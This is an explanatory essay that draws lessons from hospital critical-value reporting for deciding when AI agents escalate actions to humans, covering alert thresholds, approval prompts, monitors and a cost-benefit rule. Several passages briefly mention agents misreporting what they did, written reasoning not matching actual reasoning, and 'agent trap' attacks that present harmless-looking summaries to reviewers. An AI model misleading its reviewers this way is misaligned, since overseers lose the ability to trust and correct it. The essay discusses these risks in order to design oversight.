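# What hospital critical-result reporting teaches about escalating AI agent outputs to humans

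## How hospitals report critical results, and how agent escalation compares

In critical-result reporting, a hospital laboratory interrupts a clinician, usually by telephone, when a test result suggests that a patient may die without prompt treatment. Laboratories need to do this because they produce far more results than clinicians can read as they arrive, and very few are urgent. *Critical values in laboratory medicine* (Higgins, 2011) describes a year in which Massachusetts General Hospital reported 14 million results, about 0.25% of them critical.

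People who deploy AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent repairing a software fault may open forty files, run a dozen commands and rewrite several functions within minutes. Almost all of that is harmless, but one command might erase a customer database. The user cannot read everything, so some events have to be escalated, which means that the automated system passes a decision or finding to a person who has authority over it. Somebody has to decide in advance which events justify an interruption, who receives it, how the sender can tell that it arrived, and who is responsible for the outcome if nobody acts.

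### The origin of critical values

Critical-result reporting began at the Los Angeles County/University of Southern California Medical Center, where the pathologist George Lundberg led the laboratories. Lundberg (2023) recounts the case behind it in *The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values*. One evening in 1969, the hospital admitted a young man in a coma, with nobody to explain what had happened. He went to the neurosurgical service because he had a cut on his scalp. His blood tests were normal except for a glucose of 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres, less than a tenth of the usual level. The printed result reached the ward within two hours, but the ward staff did not pass it on, and the junior doctors, busy with several other very sick patients, did not notice it. An intern saw it the next morning and gave glucose at once, but the brain damage was irreversible and the patient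 died soon afterwards.

The laboratory had measured correctly and delivered the result on time. Lundberg's staff changed who had to make sure that somebody knew about it. Under the new rule, the responsible person in the laboratory quickly verified the result and spoke to a responsible individual by telephone rather than leaving a message. That individual agreed to find a physician who could act, and the laboratory recorded the times and names. Lundberg (2010), in *Is the critical value reporting system truly life saving?*, writes that the first list had 15 tests. His 2023 account lists 13 items, including potassium, glucose, platelet count and a positive blood culture.

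Lundberg published the scheme in March 1972 in *Medical Laboratory Observer*, a trade magazine, with a colour chart for the notice board. Within weeks hundreds of laboratories had pinned up the chart, and accreditation bodies soon made such a system compulsory. Lundberg first called the results "panic values", but critics objected that good doctors should never panic, and "critical values" replaced the term.

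The 1972 definition, which Higgins reproduces, requires that a result be "at such variance with normal as to be life-threatening" unless someone acts promptly, and that some corrective action exist. A grossly abnormal result may not meet the first condition if the patient has lived with it for years. A result that confirms an incurable disease may not meet the second, since an urgent call in the middle of the night would not help anyone.

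For agents, the condition that a remedy exists is easier to forget than the condition of danger. A message that an agent "may be uncertain" suggests possible danger but gives the reader nothing to do, so by Lundberg's definition it should be logged rather than escalated.

A result can also be important without being urgent. In *Critical lab values*, a 2024 retrospective in MLO, Lundberg describes "vital values", which require action just as much as critical ones but not immediately, such as a positive cervical smear or a culture that grows tuberculosis. Similarly, if a coding agent finds an outdated encryption library, somebody must deal with it but doesn't need to drop everything else.

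Critical values also differ from urgent test results. A doctor who suspects trouble can mark a test as urgent beforehand, and the laboratory then returns the result quickly whether or not it is normal. For critical values, laboratory staff decide when to call, using preset limits and often without knowing the patient's condition. These calls are most useful when nobody was waiting for the result. The agent equivalent is a problem the user did not think to ask about, so an instruction such as "tell me when you have finished" does not replace an escalation rule.

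Lundberg's group later redefined the laboratory test as a nine-step "brain-to-brain loop." It starts when a doctor thinks of the test, continues through collection, analysis and reporting, and ends with interpretation and action. The group counted interference at any step as a failed test, so the 1969 glucose test failed even though its result was accurate.

### A potassium of 6.8, step by step

Suppose a hospital patient's blood sample shows a potassium concentration of 6.8 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), where roughly 3.5 to 5.0 is normal. Potassium affects the electrical behaviour of heart muscle, and too much can stop the heart. The UK Kidney Association's guideline, *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* (Alfonzo, Harrison et al., 2026), classes 6.5 and above as severe and cites reports of in-hospital mortality above 30% in such patients, many of whom are already very ill.

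Laboratory software first compares the result with an alert threshold, the cutoff beyond which a result triggers an urgent message. The institution's alert list gives the threshold for each test that has one. In *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results*, the Royal College of Pathologists' guidance, Croal and Godber (2026) suggest 6.5 mmol/L as the upper limit for potassium and expect laboratories to adapt it locally, for instance by agreeing a higher figure for patients with known kidney disease. Ontario's laboratories would also call about a result of 6.8 at any hour. *A New Perspective to Longstanding Challenges with Outpatient Hyperkalemia* reports that they alert the clinician to results between 6.2 and 6.6 only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

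Before phoning in a high potassium result, the laboratory checks the sample. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst while a nurse is drawing the blood (haemolysis), the measured level rises even though the patient's own level has not. Haemolysis is common; *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites a study of one emergency department in which 32% of all samples showed some. The reading can also be falsely high if the sample is old or contaminated with EDTA, an additive in some collection tubes. Fujimaru, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Management of hyperkalemia*, warn that giving potassium-lowering treatment to a patient whose level is normal can push it dangerously low. They also say that treatment should not wait, so the check has to be quick. Alfonzo and colleagues recommend using a bedside blood gas analyser in emergencies while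 the formal laboratory measurement is pending, and taking paired samples from a large vein when staff suspect a false result.

*Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* describes how a hospital near Barcelona reports critical results. Software displays a red warning on the laboratory's screen, and staff rule out analytical error before a technician notifies whoever is responsible for the patient.

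That person is the responsible recipient, the one named individual who must act on the alert at the time it is sent. They can be hard to find, since the patient may have moved from the emergency department to a ward and the doctor who ordered the test may have gone home. Croal and Godber want laboratories to have a protocol for when they can reach neither the referring team nor a stand-in. Such a protocol is often an escalation ladder, an ordered list of people to try, with a time limit at each step. Higgins cites a survey of 623 US laboratories in which staff gave up on about 5% of calls because they couldn't reach anyone.

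Under the UK guidance, a potassium of 6.8 should be reported within two hours, usually by telephone. The caller identifies the patient by name, date of birth and record number, and gives the result with its units and the date and time of the request. If the listener does not know the patient, the caller adds relevant history or earlier results. Under the HSE's *communication of critical results for patients in the community*, the Irish guidance for patients outside hospital, the caller also says whether the result needs action within two hours or on the same day.

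The recipient then repeats the message so that the caller can check it. This step, called read-back, catches errors such as "six point eight" written down as "five point eight". Read-back is a stronger check than acknowledgement, which only records that the recipient received or opened the alert. Neither shows that anyone has treated the patient.

Treatment begins with an urgent electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. If the tracing shows the effects of high potassium, Alfonzo and colleagues suggest giving 30 millilitres of 10% calcium gluconate into a vein over ten minutes. Calcium steadies the heart but doesn't lower the potassium level. According to Fujimaru and colleagues, it starts to work within one to three minutes and wears off after 30 to 60. The July 2026 edition of the UK guideline downgraded calcium from a recommendation to a suggestion, because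 an international review had found no evidence for or against it. Insulin, given with glucose to keep the blood sugar up, moves potassium out of the blood and into cells. Staff repeat the potassium test at one, two, four, six and 24 hours. Follow-up is timely if staff do what the alert called for within the stated time.

The last step is to record the call, and Croal and Godber ask for at least the names of the caller and the person who took the call, with the date and time. They don't include what the clinician did next in that minimum, although they would like electronic alert systems to report whether staff read, understood and even acted on the message.

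### Forms of escalation in current agents

The most familiar form of escalation in agent products is the approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one agent action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, used a graded version, according to its 2025 system card. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer set a policy for each tool that allows a person to approve, edit or reject a proposed call.

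Amazon's Bedrock Agents also offers simple confirmation, along with a feature called return of control. With this feature, the agent hands the pending action back to the person or application in charge, who can change its parameters or add context before anything runs. If an agent proposes to refund a customer £400 and the right figure is £40, a clerk can correct the amount instead of rejecting the refund and starting again, as a yes-or-no prompt would require.

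An agent can also stop and ask a question because the instructions are ambiguous or it lacks a fact. The alert threshold is then inside the model, because the agent itself judges that it needs help and no outside rule triggers the question. In 2026 measurements, Anthropic found that its deployed agents checked in with users more often as tasks grew more complex. That is the right direction, but how often agents ask doesn't show whether they asked about the right things.

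In the remaining form, a monitor reads the record of what the agent has done and flags an action that has already run. AGENTSAFE, a framework from IBM, proposes auxiliary agents that run in parallel with the main one and watch for drift in its behaviour, so that people need not rely on the main agent's account of itself. This form is the closest to a laboratory's telephone call, because the patient's potassium is already high when the laboratory calls, whereas an approval prompt comes before the action.

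Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its governance framework for agents, names four categories for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. These categories are a start on an alert list like those hospitals use, but they lack numeric thresholds.

Anthropic has since moved much of the decision from fixed rules to software. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier, a program that decides which actions may run, replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the change is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. A hospital making a similar change would judge each case individually instead of comparing the result with a printed limit.

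### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Hospital laboratory | AI agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and attention | Millions of results, few of them urgent | Many actions, few of which need a person | Yes |
| Delivery | A result can reach the ward and go unread | A prompt or flag can do the same | Yes |
| Recipient | One person must own the response | One person must own the response | Yes |
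| Trigger | A measured quantity | Often a judgement about consequences | In part |
| While nobody answers | The disease continues | The agent can often pause | No |
| Errors at the source | Accidents in sampling or analysis | Accidents, and misreporting by the agent | In part |
| Cost of one more alert | Minutes of staff time | Almost nothing to the sender | No |

If a laboratory measures potassium in the same sample on a second analyser, it will get nearly the same number. Careful reviewers could disagree about how dangerous it is for an agent to delete old customer records, because the danger depends on whether a backup exists, whether the law requires the company to keep the records and what the user meant by "old". Laboratories also use judgement, for example when they agree a higher potassium limit for dialysis patients, and some properties of an agent's action are as clear as a potassium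 result, such as the amount of money it would move or whether an email address is outside the company. Designers can borrow most directly from hospitals where they can base the escalation trigger on properties like these.

Waiting for a human is usually less dangerous with an agent than with a critical result. A laboratory can report a high potassium but can't treat it, so the patient's heart stays at risk until a clinician does. An approval prompt holds the agent's action back until somebody answers, so a missing reply usually causes only a delay. Some work can't be paused safely, though. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one fending off a live intrusion gives the intruder more time while it waits. If an action is flagged after the event, it's too late to hold it back, but an operator may be able to undo it, which a hospital can't do with a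 cardiac arrest. Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as one unit.

Hospitals are better placed to catch errors at the source. A haemolysed sample gives a misleading result by accident, and the laboratory has independent ways to detect the problem. An agent often writes the summary that the human uses to decide, and that summary may be wrong about what the agent did or why. Anthropic's research found that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the reasoning behind its answer. Attackers can exploit the same gap. A 2026 Google DeepMind paper on "agent traps" anticipates attacks that make an agent present a harmless-looking summary to a tired reviewer. The agent equivalent of checking the sample therefore has to use evidence that the agent did not write, such as the log of its tool calls.

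Sending an alert also takes an agent almost no effort. In the US survey that Higgins cites, laboratory staff took six minutes on average to communicate one critical result for a hospital inpatient and 14 for an outpatient. A laboratory that lengthens its alert list has to find that staff time, so it has its own incentive to keep the list short. Automated electronic alerts weaken that incentive in hospitals too. An agent can issue a hundred prompts in an afternoon, and a company can run a thousand agents, while all the work falls on the people who read the prompts. People pay less attention to each alert as alerts become more frequent or more often needless, which is known as alert fatigue. Anthropic describes it among Claude Code's users, who stop looking closely at what they approve. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

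## How thresholds are chosen, and how good the evidence for them is

A potassium of 6.3 mmol/L calls for an urgent message under the Croatian list (above 6.0) and the Australasian one (above 6.2), but not under the UK guidance, which suggests 6.5. High potassium is equally dangerous in all these places. The thresholds differ because different groups chose them, and none of those groups had good evidence.

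### Where the numbers come from

*What Alert Thresholds Should Be Used to Identify Critical Risk Results* (Campbell, Georgiou and colleagues, 2016) reviewed two decades of papers on alert thresholds for common blood tests in adults. In 70% of the papers, individual institutions had set their own thresholds. Another 18% contained thresholds from surveys of laboratories or clinicians. Almost half of the papers (46%) referred to one or both of two American laboratory surveys from the early 1990s. Six professional bodies had recommended starter lists, but only three of those bodies were collaborations between pathologists and clinicians.

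The reviewers found similar thresholds in North America, Europe and Asia. This agreement is not strong evidence that the thresholds are right, because many of them were informed by the same surveys and so were not chosen independently.

Gerald Kost, a pathologist at the University of California, Davis, published the first national surveys of critical limits between 1990 and 1993. MLO's *Table of Critical Limits* (2025) says that 92 medical centres responded. The centres reported which limits they used, but nobody checked whether patients did better under one limit than another. The surveys are therefore evidence only of what was normal in American hospitals around 1990.

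Laboratories have good practical reasons to copy each other's thresholds, such as avoiding an eccentric one. CAP TODAY's *Critical values* describes a review of cutoffs at Emory University's hospitals. The team read Kost's 1990 survey and a later one by the College of American Pathologists, and its leader spoke to laboratory directors at six academic centres. However, if every hospital does this, each new survey mostly measures the influence of the previous one.

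The Croatian Chamber of Medical Biochemists sets its upper limit for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, at 654 micromoles per litre. That number is the average of the limits American hospitals gave in 1990. Only about nine of the 92 centres listed a limit for creatinine, and their limits ranged from 177 to 1,326. The Croatian limits for bilirubin, uric acid and newborn potassium also match the 1990 averages. Šonjić, Nikler and colleagues (2019) say in *Clinician's opinion about critical risk results* that the Croatian list is based on a document from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry, which is probably how the American averages reached it.

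Šonjić and colleagues asked doctors at a Zagreb hospital what they thought of that list. Of the 48 who wanted to hear about critical results, 13 proposed different cutoffs, usually giving no reason or citing experience. Three anaesthetists, however, cited guidelines for invasive procedures. They wanted a call when platelets, which help blood to clot, fell below 80 billion per litre instead of 20 billion. A count of 60 billion may be safe for a patient resting in bed but not for one about to have a needle put near the spine. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the recipient of the result is about to do, which a national average can't take into account.

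### What changed between 1990 and 2023

In 2023, the critical-result lists that 26 US university hospitals had posted online contained a median of 62 tests, with a range of 21 to 116. Hospitals' upper limits for potassium ranged from 5.0 to 8.0 mmol/L in 1990, but only from 6.0 to 6.5 mmol/L in 2023.

The limits may have become more similar because hospitals learned from experience or copied one another, or because the later sample contained more similar hospitals. Learning should have moved the typical limit towards whatever value protects patients best, but the median for potassium was 6.0 in both years. Copying would leave the median unchanged and bring the outliers closer to it, as the figures show.

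Sampling also explains some of the narrowing. A sample of 92 hospitals will usually contain more extreme values than a sample of 26, even if nothing has changed, and university hospitals probably resemble one another more than hospitals in general do. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the standard deviation also halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, and it doesn't shrink just because a sample is smaller. The most likely explanation seems to be copying among a more uniform set of hospitals.

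The lower limit for glucose is the best candidate for one that hospitals changed in response to clinical evidence. Its median rose from 45 to 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), closer to the 54 at which the brain starts to run short of sugar, and MLO suggests that hospitals may have been responding to that threshold. But when Shah, Dohner and colleagues (2025) compared 50 hospital lists with the 1990 figures in *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation*, they found that the median lower limit for platelets had dropped from 30 to 20 thousand per microlitre, further from the 50 that marks a severe shortage.

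Hospitals disagree again in a larger and more mixed sample. Osher and Kost (2026), in *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, collected lists from 417 US hospitals. The lists include the INR, a test of how slowly blood clots, for which the normal target is 2 to 3 in patients on blood thinners. Hospitals' upper limits for adults ranged from 3 to 8, so one hospital would raise an alert about a patient whose treatment was going to plan. Most set the limit at 5 or higher, although the odds of bleeding in the brain are almost nine times higher at an INR of 4 or above than in the target range.

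Osher and Kost were mainly interested in tests that staff run at the bedside. Only 94 of the 417 hospitals listed any thresholds for these. The lower limit for bedside glucose ranged from 40 to 70 mg/dL across the 73 hospitals that had one, and 51 of them set it below 54. Some hospitals had different limits for the same substance depending on whether a bedside device or the central laboratory measured it.

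They regard limits that differ from clinical guidance as a risk to patients. They may be right, but an alert threshold doesn't have to equal a treatment threshold. A nurse who runs a bedside glucose test sees the result immediately and can often give sugar without asking anyone, so a call to a doctor adds less than it would for a laboratory result that nobody on the ward has seen. A hospital could reasonably set a lower limit for bedside tests for that reason, though nothing in the lists shows that any did.

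### Why outcome studies have not settled it

The obvious remedy is to study what happened to patients. The 2016 review found nine studies that did this, but none dealt with confounding, which occurs when another factor influences both what is being studied and the outcome. Very ill patients are more likely both to have extreme test results and to die. A patient with overwhelming infection and failing kidneys may have a potassium of 6.5 and die of the infection. If researchers only count deaths at each potassium level, that death makes 6.5 look more dangerous than it is, and makes a phone call about the result look more useful than it would have been.

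Counting deaths among patients with an abnormal result can greatly overstate how many deaths the abnormality caused. *An evidence- and risk-based approach to a harmonized laboratory alert list* (Campbell, Lam and Horvath, 2019) discusses a five-year study in which 890 patients diagnosed with high potassium died. The investigators could attribute only four of those deaths to the potassium itself.

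Doering, Plapp and Crawford (2014), in *Establishing an Evidence Base for Critical Laboratory Value Thresholds*, used much more data, from 165,066 hospital admissions. They judged the existing threshold for high potassium to be well placed, the one for high haemoglobin too cautious and the one for high lactate not cautious enough. The death rate within 48 hours was 2.5% at a potassium of 5.8 to 5.9, 2.7% at 6.0 to 6.1, 3.2% at 6.2 to 6.3 and 3.9% above 6.4. They settled on 6.2, although the death rate rises gradually through that value. A smaller study counted cardiac arrests and shock rather than deaths. These occurred in 9% of episodes with a potassium between 6 and 7, 26% between 7 and 8, and 92% above 8, and its investigators recommended a threshold of 7.0.

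In *Outcome-Based Critical Result Thresholds in the Adult Patient Population*, Tan, Yang and colleagues used an intensive-care database to set each threshold where the predicted probability of death reached 90%, which gave 6.6 for high potassium. This method identifies patients who will probably die, but alerts are meant to identify patients who will live if somebody acts, and the two groups may differ.

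Existing alerts also make the data harder to interpret. Laboratories have telephoned doctors about high potassium for decades, so the patients above the threshold are the ones whose doctors received a call. If the calls save lives, they lower the death rate above the threshold and make those results look less dangerous than they would be without a call.

Researchers can avoid much of this by using regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a threshold with patients just below it. In Wales, laboratory software issues a kidney alert when a patient's creatinine has risen by 50%. A patient with a 49% rise is much like one with a 51% rise, except that only the second is likely to trigger an alert. Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues used this comparison in *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, which covered a population of 3.1 million adults, and found no effect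 on deaths or hospital admissions. Seven of the eight Welsh health boards only printed the alert under the result, but the findings were similar in the one that also telephoned. For hospital patients, the confidence interval for the change in deaths within a year ran from a fall of 3.1 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, so a modest benefit is still possible.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from Stanford Hospital. Software scored each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100. At 65 it alerted the nurse and doctor, who were then supposed to meet and work through a checklist. For patients at the cutoff, the intervention lowered the chance of an emergency (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage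 points. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on scores that no clinician had seen and found no significant difference. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the researchers detected no fall in deaths.

Regression discontinuity measures the effect of an alert only for patients at the cutoff, which is normally a limitation but is an advantage when setting a threshold. If alerts at the cutoff do a lot of good, the cutoff should probably move to include more patients, and if they do nothing, it should probably move to include fewer.

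Randomised trials would be better still. Campbell, Lam and Horvath rule them out for high potassium because it would be unethical to leave patients untreated. That objection is weaker against a trial comparing two thresholds already in use, such as 6.2 and 6.5, since every patient would get care that some health system considers acceptable. A randomised trial has already informed a treatment threshold. An intensive care unit at Guy's and St Thomas' in London used to give potassium into a vein whenever the level fell below 4.5. According to *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit*, the unit lowered that trigger to 3.6 in July 2025 after reviewing a trial called TIGHT K.

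### The Australasian method

Laboratories need an alert list now, even if the evidence is weak. Campbell and colleagues set out a six-step method for laboratories in Australia and New Zealand and applied it to high potassium as an example.

They began with the literature, where 62 papers gave upper limits between 5.5 and 7.0 mmol/L, with a median of 6.2. They then graded the evidence, ranking outcome studies highest, followed by recommendations from professional bodies, surveys, and finally the thresholds of individual laboratories. Within each grade, they ranked thresholds that laboratory staff and clinicians had chosen together above those that either group had chosen alone.

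The group then analysed the risk, asking what harm the result might lead to, how likely and severe that harm was, how quickly treatment had to start, and whether the ordinary reporting route would be too slow. They advised each laboratory to match its threshold to the level at which local doctors begin aggressive treatment, which ties the alert to an action the recipient will take. They advised laboratories with no local protocol to use 6.2.

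They also checked whether one limit would suit every patient and sample. They set a limit of 7.0 for infants up to six months old because newborns tolerate more potassium. The infant limit for plasma was lower, at 6.5, because plasma comes from unclotted blood and clotting releases potassium.

They then estimated the workload. Nine public hospitals in and around Sydney produced 1,789 potassium results a day from patients older than six months. Of these, 45 were above 5.5, 13 above 6.0, eight above 6.2 and four above 6.5. A limit of 6.2 therefore meant about one call a day for each of the seven laboratories. Finally, they asked senior clinicians, and 57 of 79 agreed with 6.2.

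The method can't create evidence that doesn't exist. The 6.2 threshold still rests on the study by Doering, Plapp and Crawford, in which the death rate rises smoothly, with no jump at 6.2. The method's advantage is that each entry on the list carries its source and evidence grade, so a laboratory that wants to change a number can see what evidence it would be overruling. An agent's alert list could do the same by recording, for instance, that a £500 limit on refunds came from one manager's guess in March.

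### The decision rule

The Australasian group weighed harm and workload separately, but the two can go into one calculation. Suppose an agent is about to act. If it escalates, somebody bears a cost C, which includes the minutes spent reading, the effort of returning to other work and any delay to the agent's task. With probability p, that person's attention changes the outcome and avoids a loss B. The expected benefit is p × B, so escalation is worthwhile when

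p × B > C, which is the same as p > C/B.

The threshold is therefore p = C/B. Lundberg's two conditions for a critical value fit this rule. Danger to life makes B large, and the existence of a remedy keeps p above zero.

Suppose a coding agent wants to rename a function throughout a project. Version control keeps the old text, so undoing a mistake would take about £10 of a developer's time. If an interruption costs £2, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If the agent instead wants to delete a customer database that has no backup, and a wrongful deletion would cost £50,000, the threshold falls to 2/50,000, or one in 25,000. If review would prevent a mistake in 1% of cases for either action, reviewing the renaming is worth 10p and reviewing the deletion is worth £500, so the agent should rename the function without asking but ask before deleting the database.

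Here p is the probability that the agent is wrong multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices the error and stops it. If a reviewer catches half of the bad renamings, the prompt is worthwhile only when the agent has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If the prompt shows too little for anyone to judge, p is close to zero and the prompt doesn't help, even for a very dangerous action. That action needs a better prompt or an outright block.

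*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule of the same form, in which an agent should escalate when its probability of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the human's labour cost to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure. The model treats the human's answer as correct by definition, so it doesn't need to allow for missed errors.

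C is also easy to underestimate. Suppose the Sydney laboratories lowered their potassium limit from 6.2 to 5.5. They would make 37 more calls a day, which would cost £370 at £10 of staff time each. If a life is valued at £2 million, preventing one death every 15 years would cover the cost of the extra calls. On those figures, almost any hospital should lower its limit. Either calls about mildly raised potassium prevent very little harm, or C is much higher than the cost of staff time. Both are plausible, and if C is higher, the most likely reason is alert fatigue.

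Some designers set thresholds by the number of alerts they can tolerate instead of estimating B. Nagoya City University Hospital set its electronic alerts for potassium and other salts to trigger on roughly the highest 1% and lowest 1% of results, partly to limit alert fatigue, according to *Changes in clinical practice patterns and outcomes of hyponatremia*. *LEASH* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that operate a computer, which sets the uncertainty cutoff so that a target share of tasks passes to a stronger agent. This keeps the workload predictable, but the most unusual events aren't necessarily the most harmful.

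However designers choose a threshold, they should state the resulting workload as a number of cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting a threshold's rates into the expected length of the human queue. If agents take 20,000 actions a day and escalate 1% of them, people receive 200 prompts a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person nearly seven hours.

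### Confidence or consequence as the trigger

The simplest trigger is for an agent to ask for help when it reports low confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this approach with eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or remove a comment. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy.

The accuracy at which a model was as likely to act as to escalate also varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. Changing the model can therefore move the threshold without anyone deciding to move it. All eight models are well behind the current frontier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones, but a deployer would have to rerun the test to find out.

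Instructions helped some models more than others. The researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating. With this instruction, the share of correct choices by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rose only from 62% to 64%. It rose to 79% when the model could also reason at length first. Training on worked examples of this trade-off calculation brought it to almost 100%, but only while the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the researchers removed that accuracy figure, which agents in ordinary use rarely have, the model made up its own and the score fell to about 84%.

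Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score leaves out B. An agent may be 80% sure of both a web search and a bank transfer, but only the transfer needs a person. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared different triggers in a simulation of tasks with 20 actions each. Fifty-eight percent of the actions only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Each trigger could send actions to an automatic check, a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage) or a human, and all had the same computing budget. A task counted as harmful if at least one high-consequence action failed.

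| What triggers scrutiny | Harmful tasks | Actions sent to a human | Tasks with no failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Estimated chance of failure | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Estimated consequence | 4.4% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Chance of failure × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL (the product, plus the cost of each kind of scrutiny) | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |

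Confidence prevented the most errors overall but, among the triggers, the fewest harmful ones, because it directed scrutiny to mistakes that hardly mattered. The simulation had already corrected the confidence scores for miscalibration, so this trigger could do worse with real agents. CASEL came close to the simple product on harm with about 30% fewer requests to humans. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it from matching the kind of scrutiny to how reversible an action was, harmful tasks rose to 15.5%.

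These results depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, particularly that human approval removes 96% of failures however many requests people receive. If reviewers get careless as requests pile up, the triggers that send the most actions to humans would lose some of their advantage. The comparison also favored consequence, because the definition of a harmful task was based on it. The ranking is a reason to prefer consequence over confidence, but the percentages aren't forecasts.

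Another advantage of consequence is that software can estimate much of it without asking the agent. Zhang and colleagues start with a fixed severity for each tool, based on facts such as whether it can change data or move money, and then adjust it for the size of the action, such as the number of records. A limit on the amount of a payment still applies when an agent is mistaken or misleading about its own reliability.

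Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines the two kinds of trigger in one rule. An agent escalates if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the action would exceed a budget. Any one condition is enough, so an overconfident agent still has to ask before an irreversible action. This protection matters because the models in *Act or Escalate?* often overrated themselves.

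The drawback is that the rule never weighs the conditions against each other. An agent can't unsend an email confirming a lunch booking, so it would have to ask first, even though a mistake would do almost no harm. It would also ask about a harmless search whenever it was unsure. Yet if it was confident and within budget, it could take a shop's website offline without asking, because somebody can restore the site, even though the shop can't recover the lost sales. The C/B rule handles all three cases correctly if the estimates are roughly right. A reasonable compromise is to use C/B for most actions but require approval, however confident the agent is, for irreversible actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

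*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. The gate blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person. A hospital alert list has the opposite default, since the laboratory doesn't telephone about unlisted results. This is tolerable because those results still appear in the patient's record and the range of tests is known in advance. An agent with a new tool may do something nobody has thought of, so it is safer to send unlisted actions to a person, at least until somebody has classified them.

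### Outcome data a deployer could collect

A laboratory can't withhold a call about a dangerous result to see what happens, but a company running agents can do something close to that when the actions are reversible. It can send a random half of the actions near its threshold for review, let the other half run, and count how many in each group go wrong. The difference between the two failure rates is p, which hospital studies have struggled to isolate.

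In the renaming example, borderline actions are those where review prevents a failure about one time in five. If 25% fail without review and 5% fail with it, comparing 500 unreviewed actions with 500 reviewed ones would measure the difference to within about four percentage points. A busy team of agents could produce that many borderline actions in days. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues had 22 months of data and 963 patients near the cutoff, and their estimate was uncertain by about ten points either way.

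A company that doesn't want to randomise can copy the Welsh and Stanford studies by comparing actions just above and just below the cutoff of a numerical risk score. It should also save the scores from a period before the alerts go live. Any jump in outcomes at the cutoff during that period can't be an effect of the alerts, so it would mean the comparison is flawed.

Reviewers' decisions are useful data too, but an approval may only mean that the reviewer trusted the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends getting an independent judgement before showing the agent's recommendation, and comparing human verdicts with the monitor's decisions at each level of risk. A company also needs to inspect a random sample of the actions that ran without escalation, because otherwise it would learn about false alarms but find out about missed problems only when they caused visible damage.

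None of these methods works well for irreversible actions. At a threshold of one in 25,000, an experiment would need hundreds of thousands of actions in each group, and every failure would do permanent damage. A company can instead replay actions in a copy of the system, including actions that a reviewer refused, to see what they would have done. Hospitals have no comparable way to find out what would have happened to a patient without the call. A replay is only as accurate as the copy, and while it can show that a command would have deleted 40,000 customer records, somebody still has to judge how much harm losing them would do.

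## How alert lists are tuned

Laboratories tend to tune their alert lists by workload, because any hospital can count the calls a threshold produces and few know how many patients it has saved. They estimate how many calls a different threshold would produce, then ask clinicians whether they could safely do without the calls it would eliminate.

### The method at two American hospitals

The laboratory first records the test, value, ward and time of every critical result for several months, then plots how many results fall at each value. Mildly abnormal results are usually far more common than extreme ones, so a small change in the limit can remove a large share of the calls. Staff estimate the effect of a new limit by counting the results between it and the old one. They compare the proposed limit with those in published surveys and at similar hospitals, then take it to a committee of clinicians.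 If the committee approves, the laboratory announces a date and changes the limit. It should then watch for patients who are harmed because their results were not phoned through.

In *Analysis of laboratory critical value reporting at a large academic medical center*, Dighe, Rao and colleagues (2006) counted 37,503 critical values among one year's 14 million results at Massachusetts General Hospital. Moving the lower limit for glucose from 60 to 45 mg/dL removed 2,136 calls a year, or about 214 hours of staff time at six minutes a call.

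The study is less clear about where the calls went. In its text, intensive care accounts for half of all calls, but in its table it accounts for half of the calls about inpatients, a smaller number. Anyone using the study to decide where to cut calls would need to know which is right, because intensive care staff watch their patients constantly and probably gain least from a call.

A glucose limit of 45 was ordinary at the time, but the median limit has since risen to 50, so many hospitals would now make some of the calls that Massachusetts General dropped.

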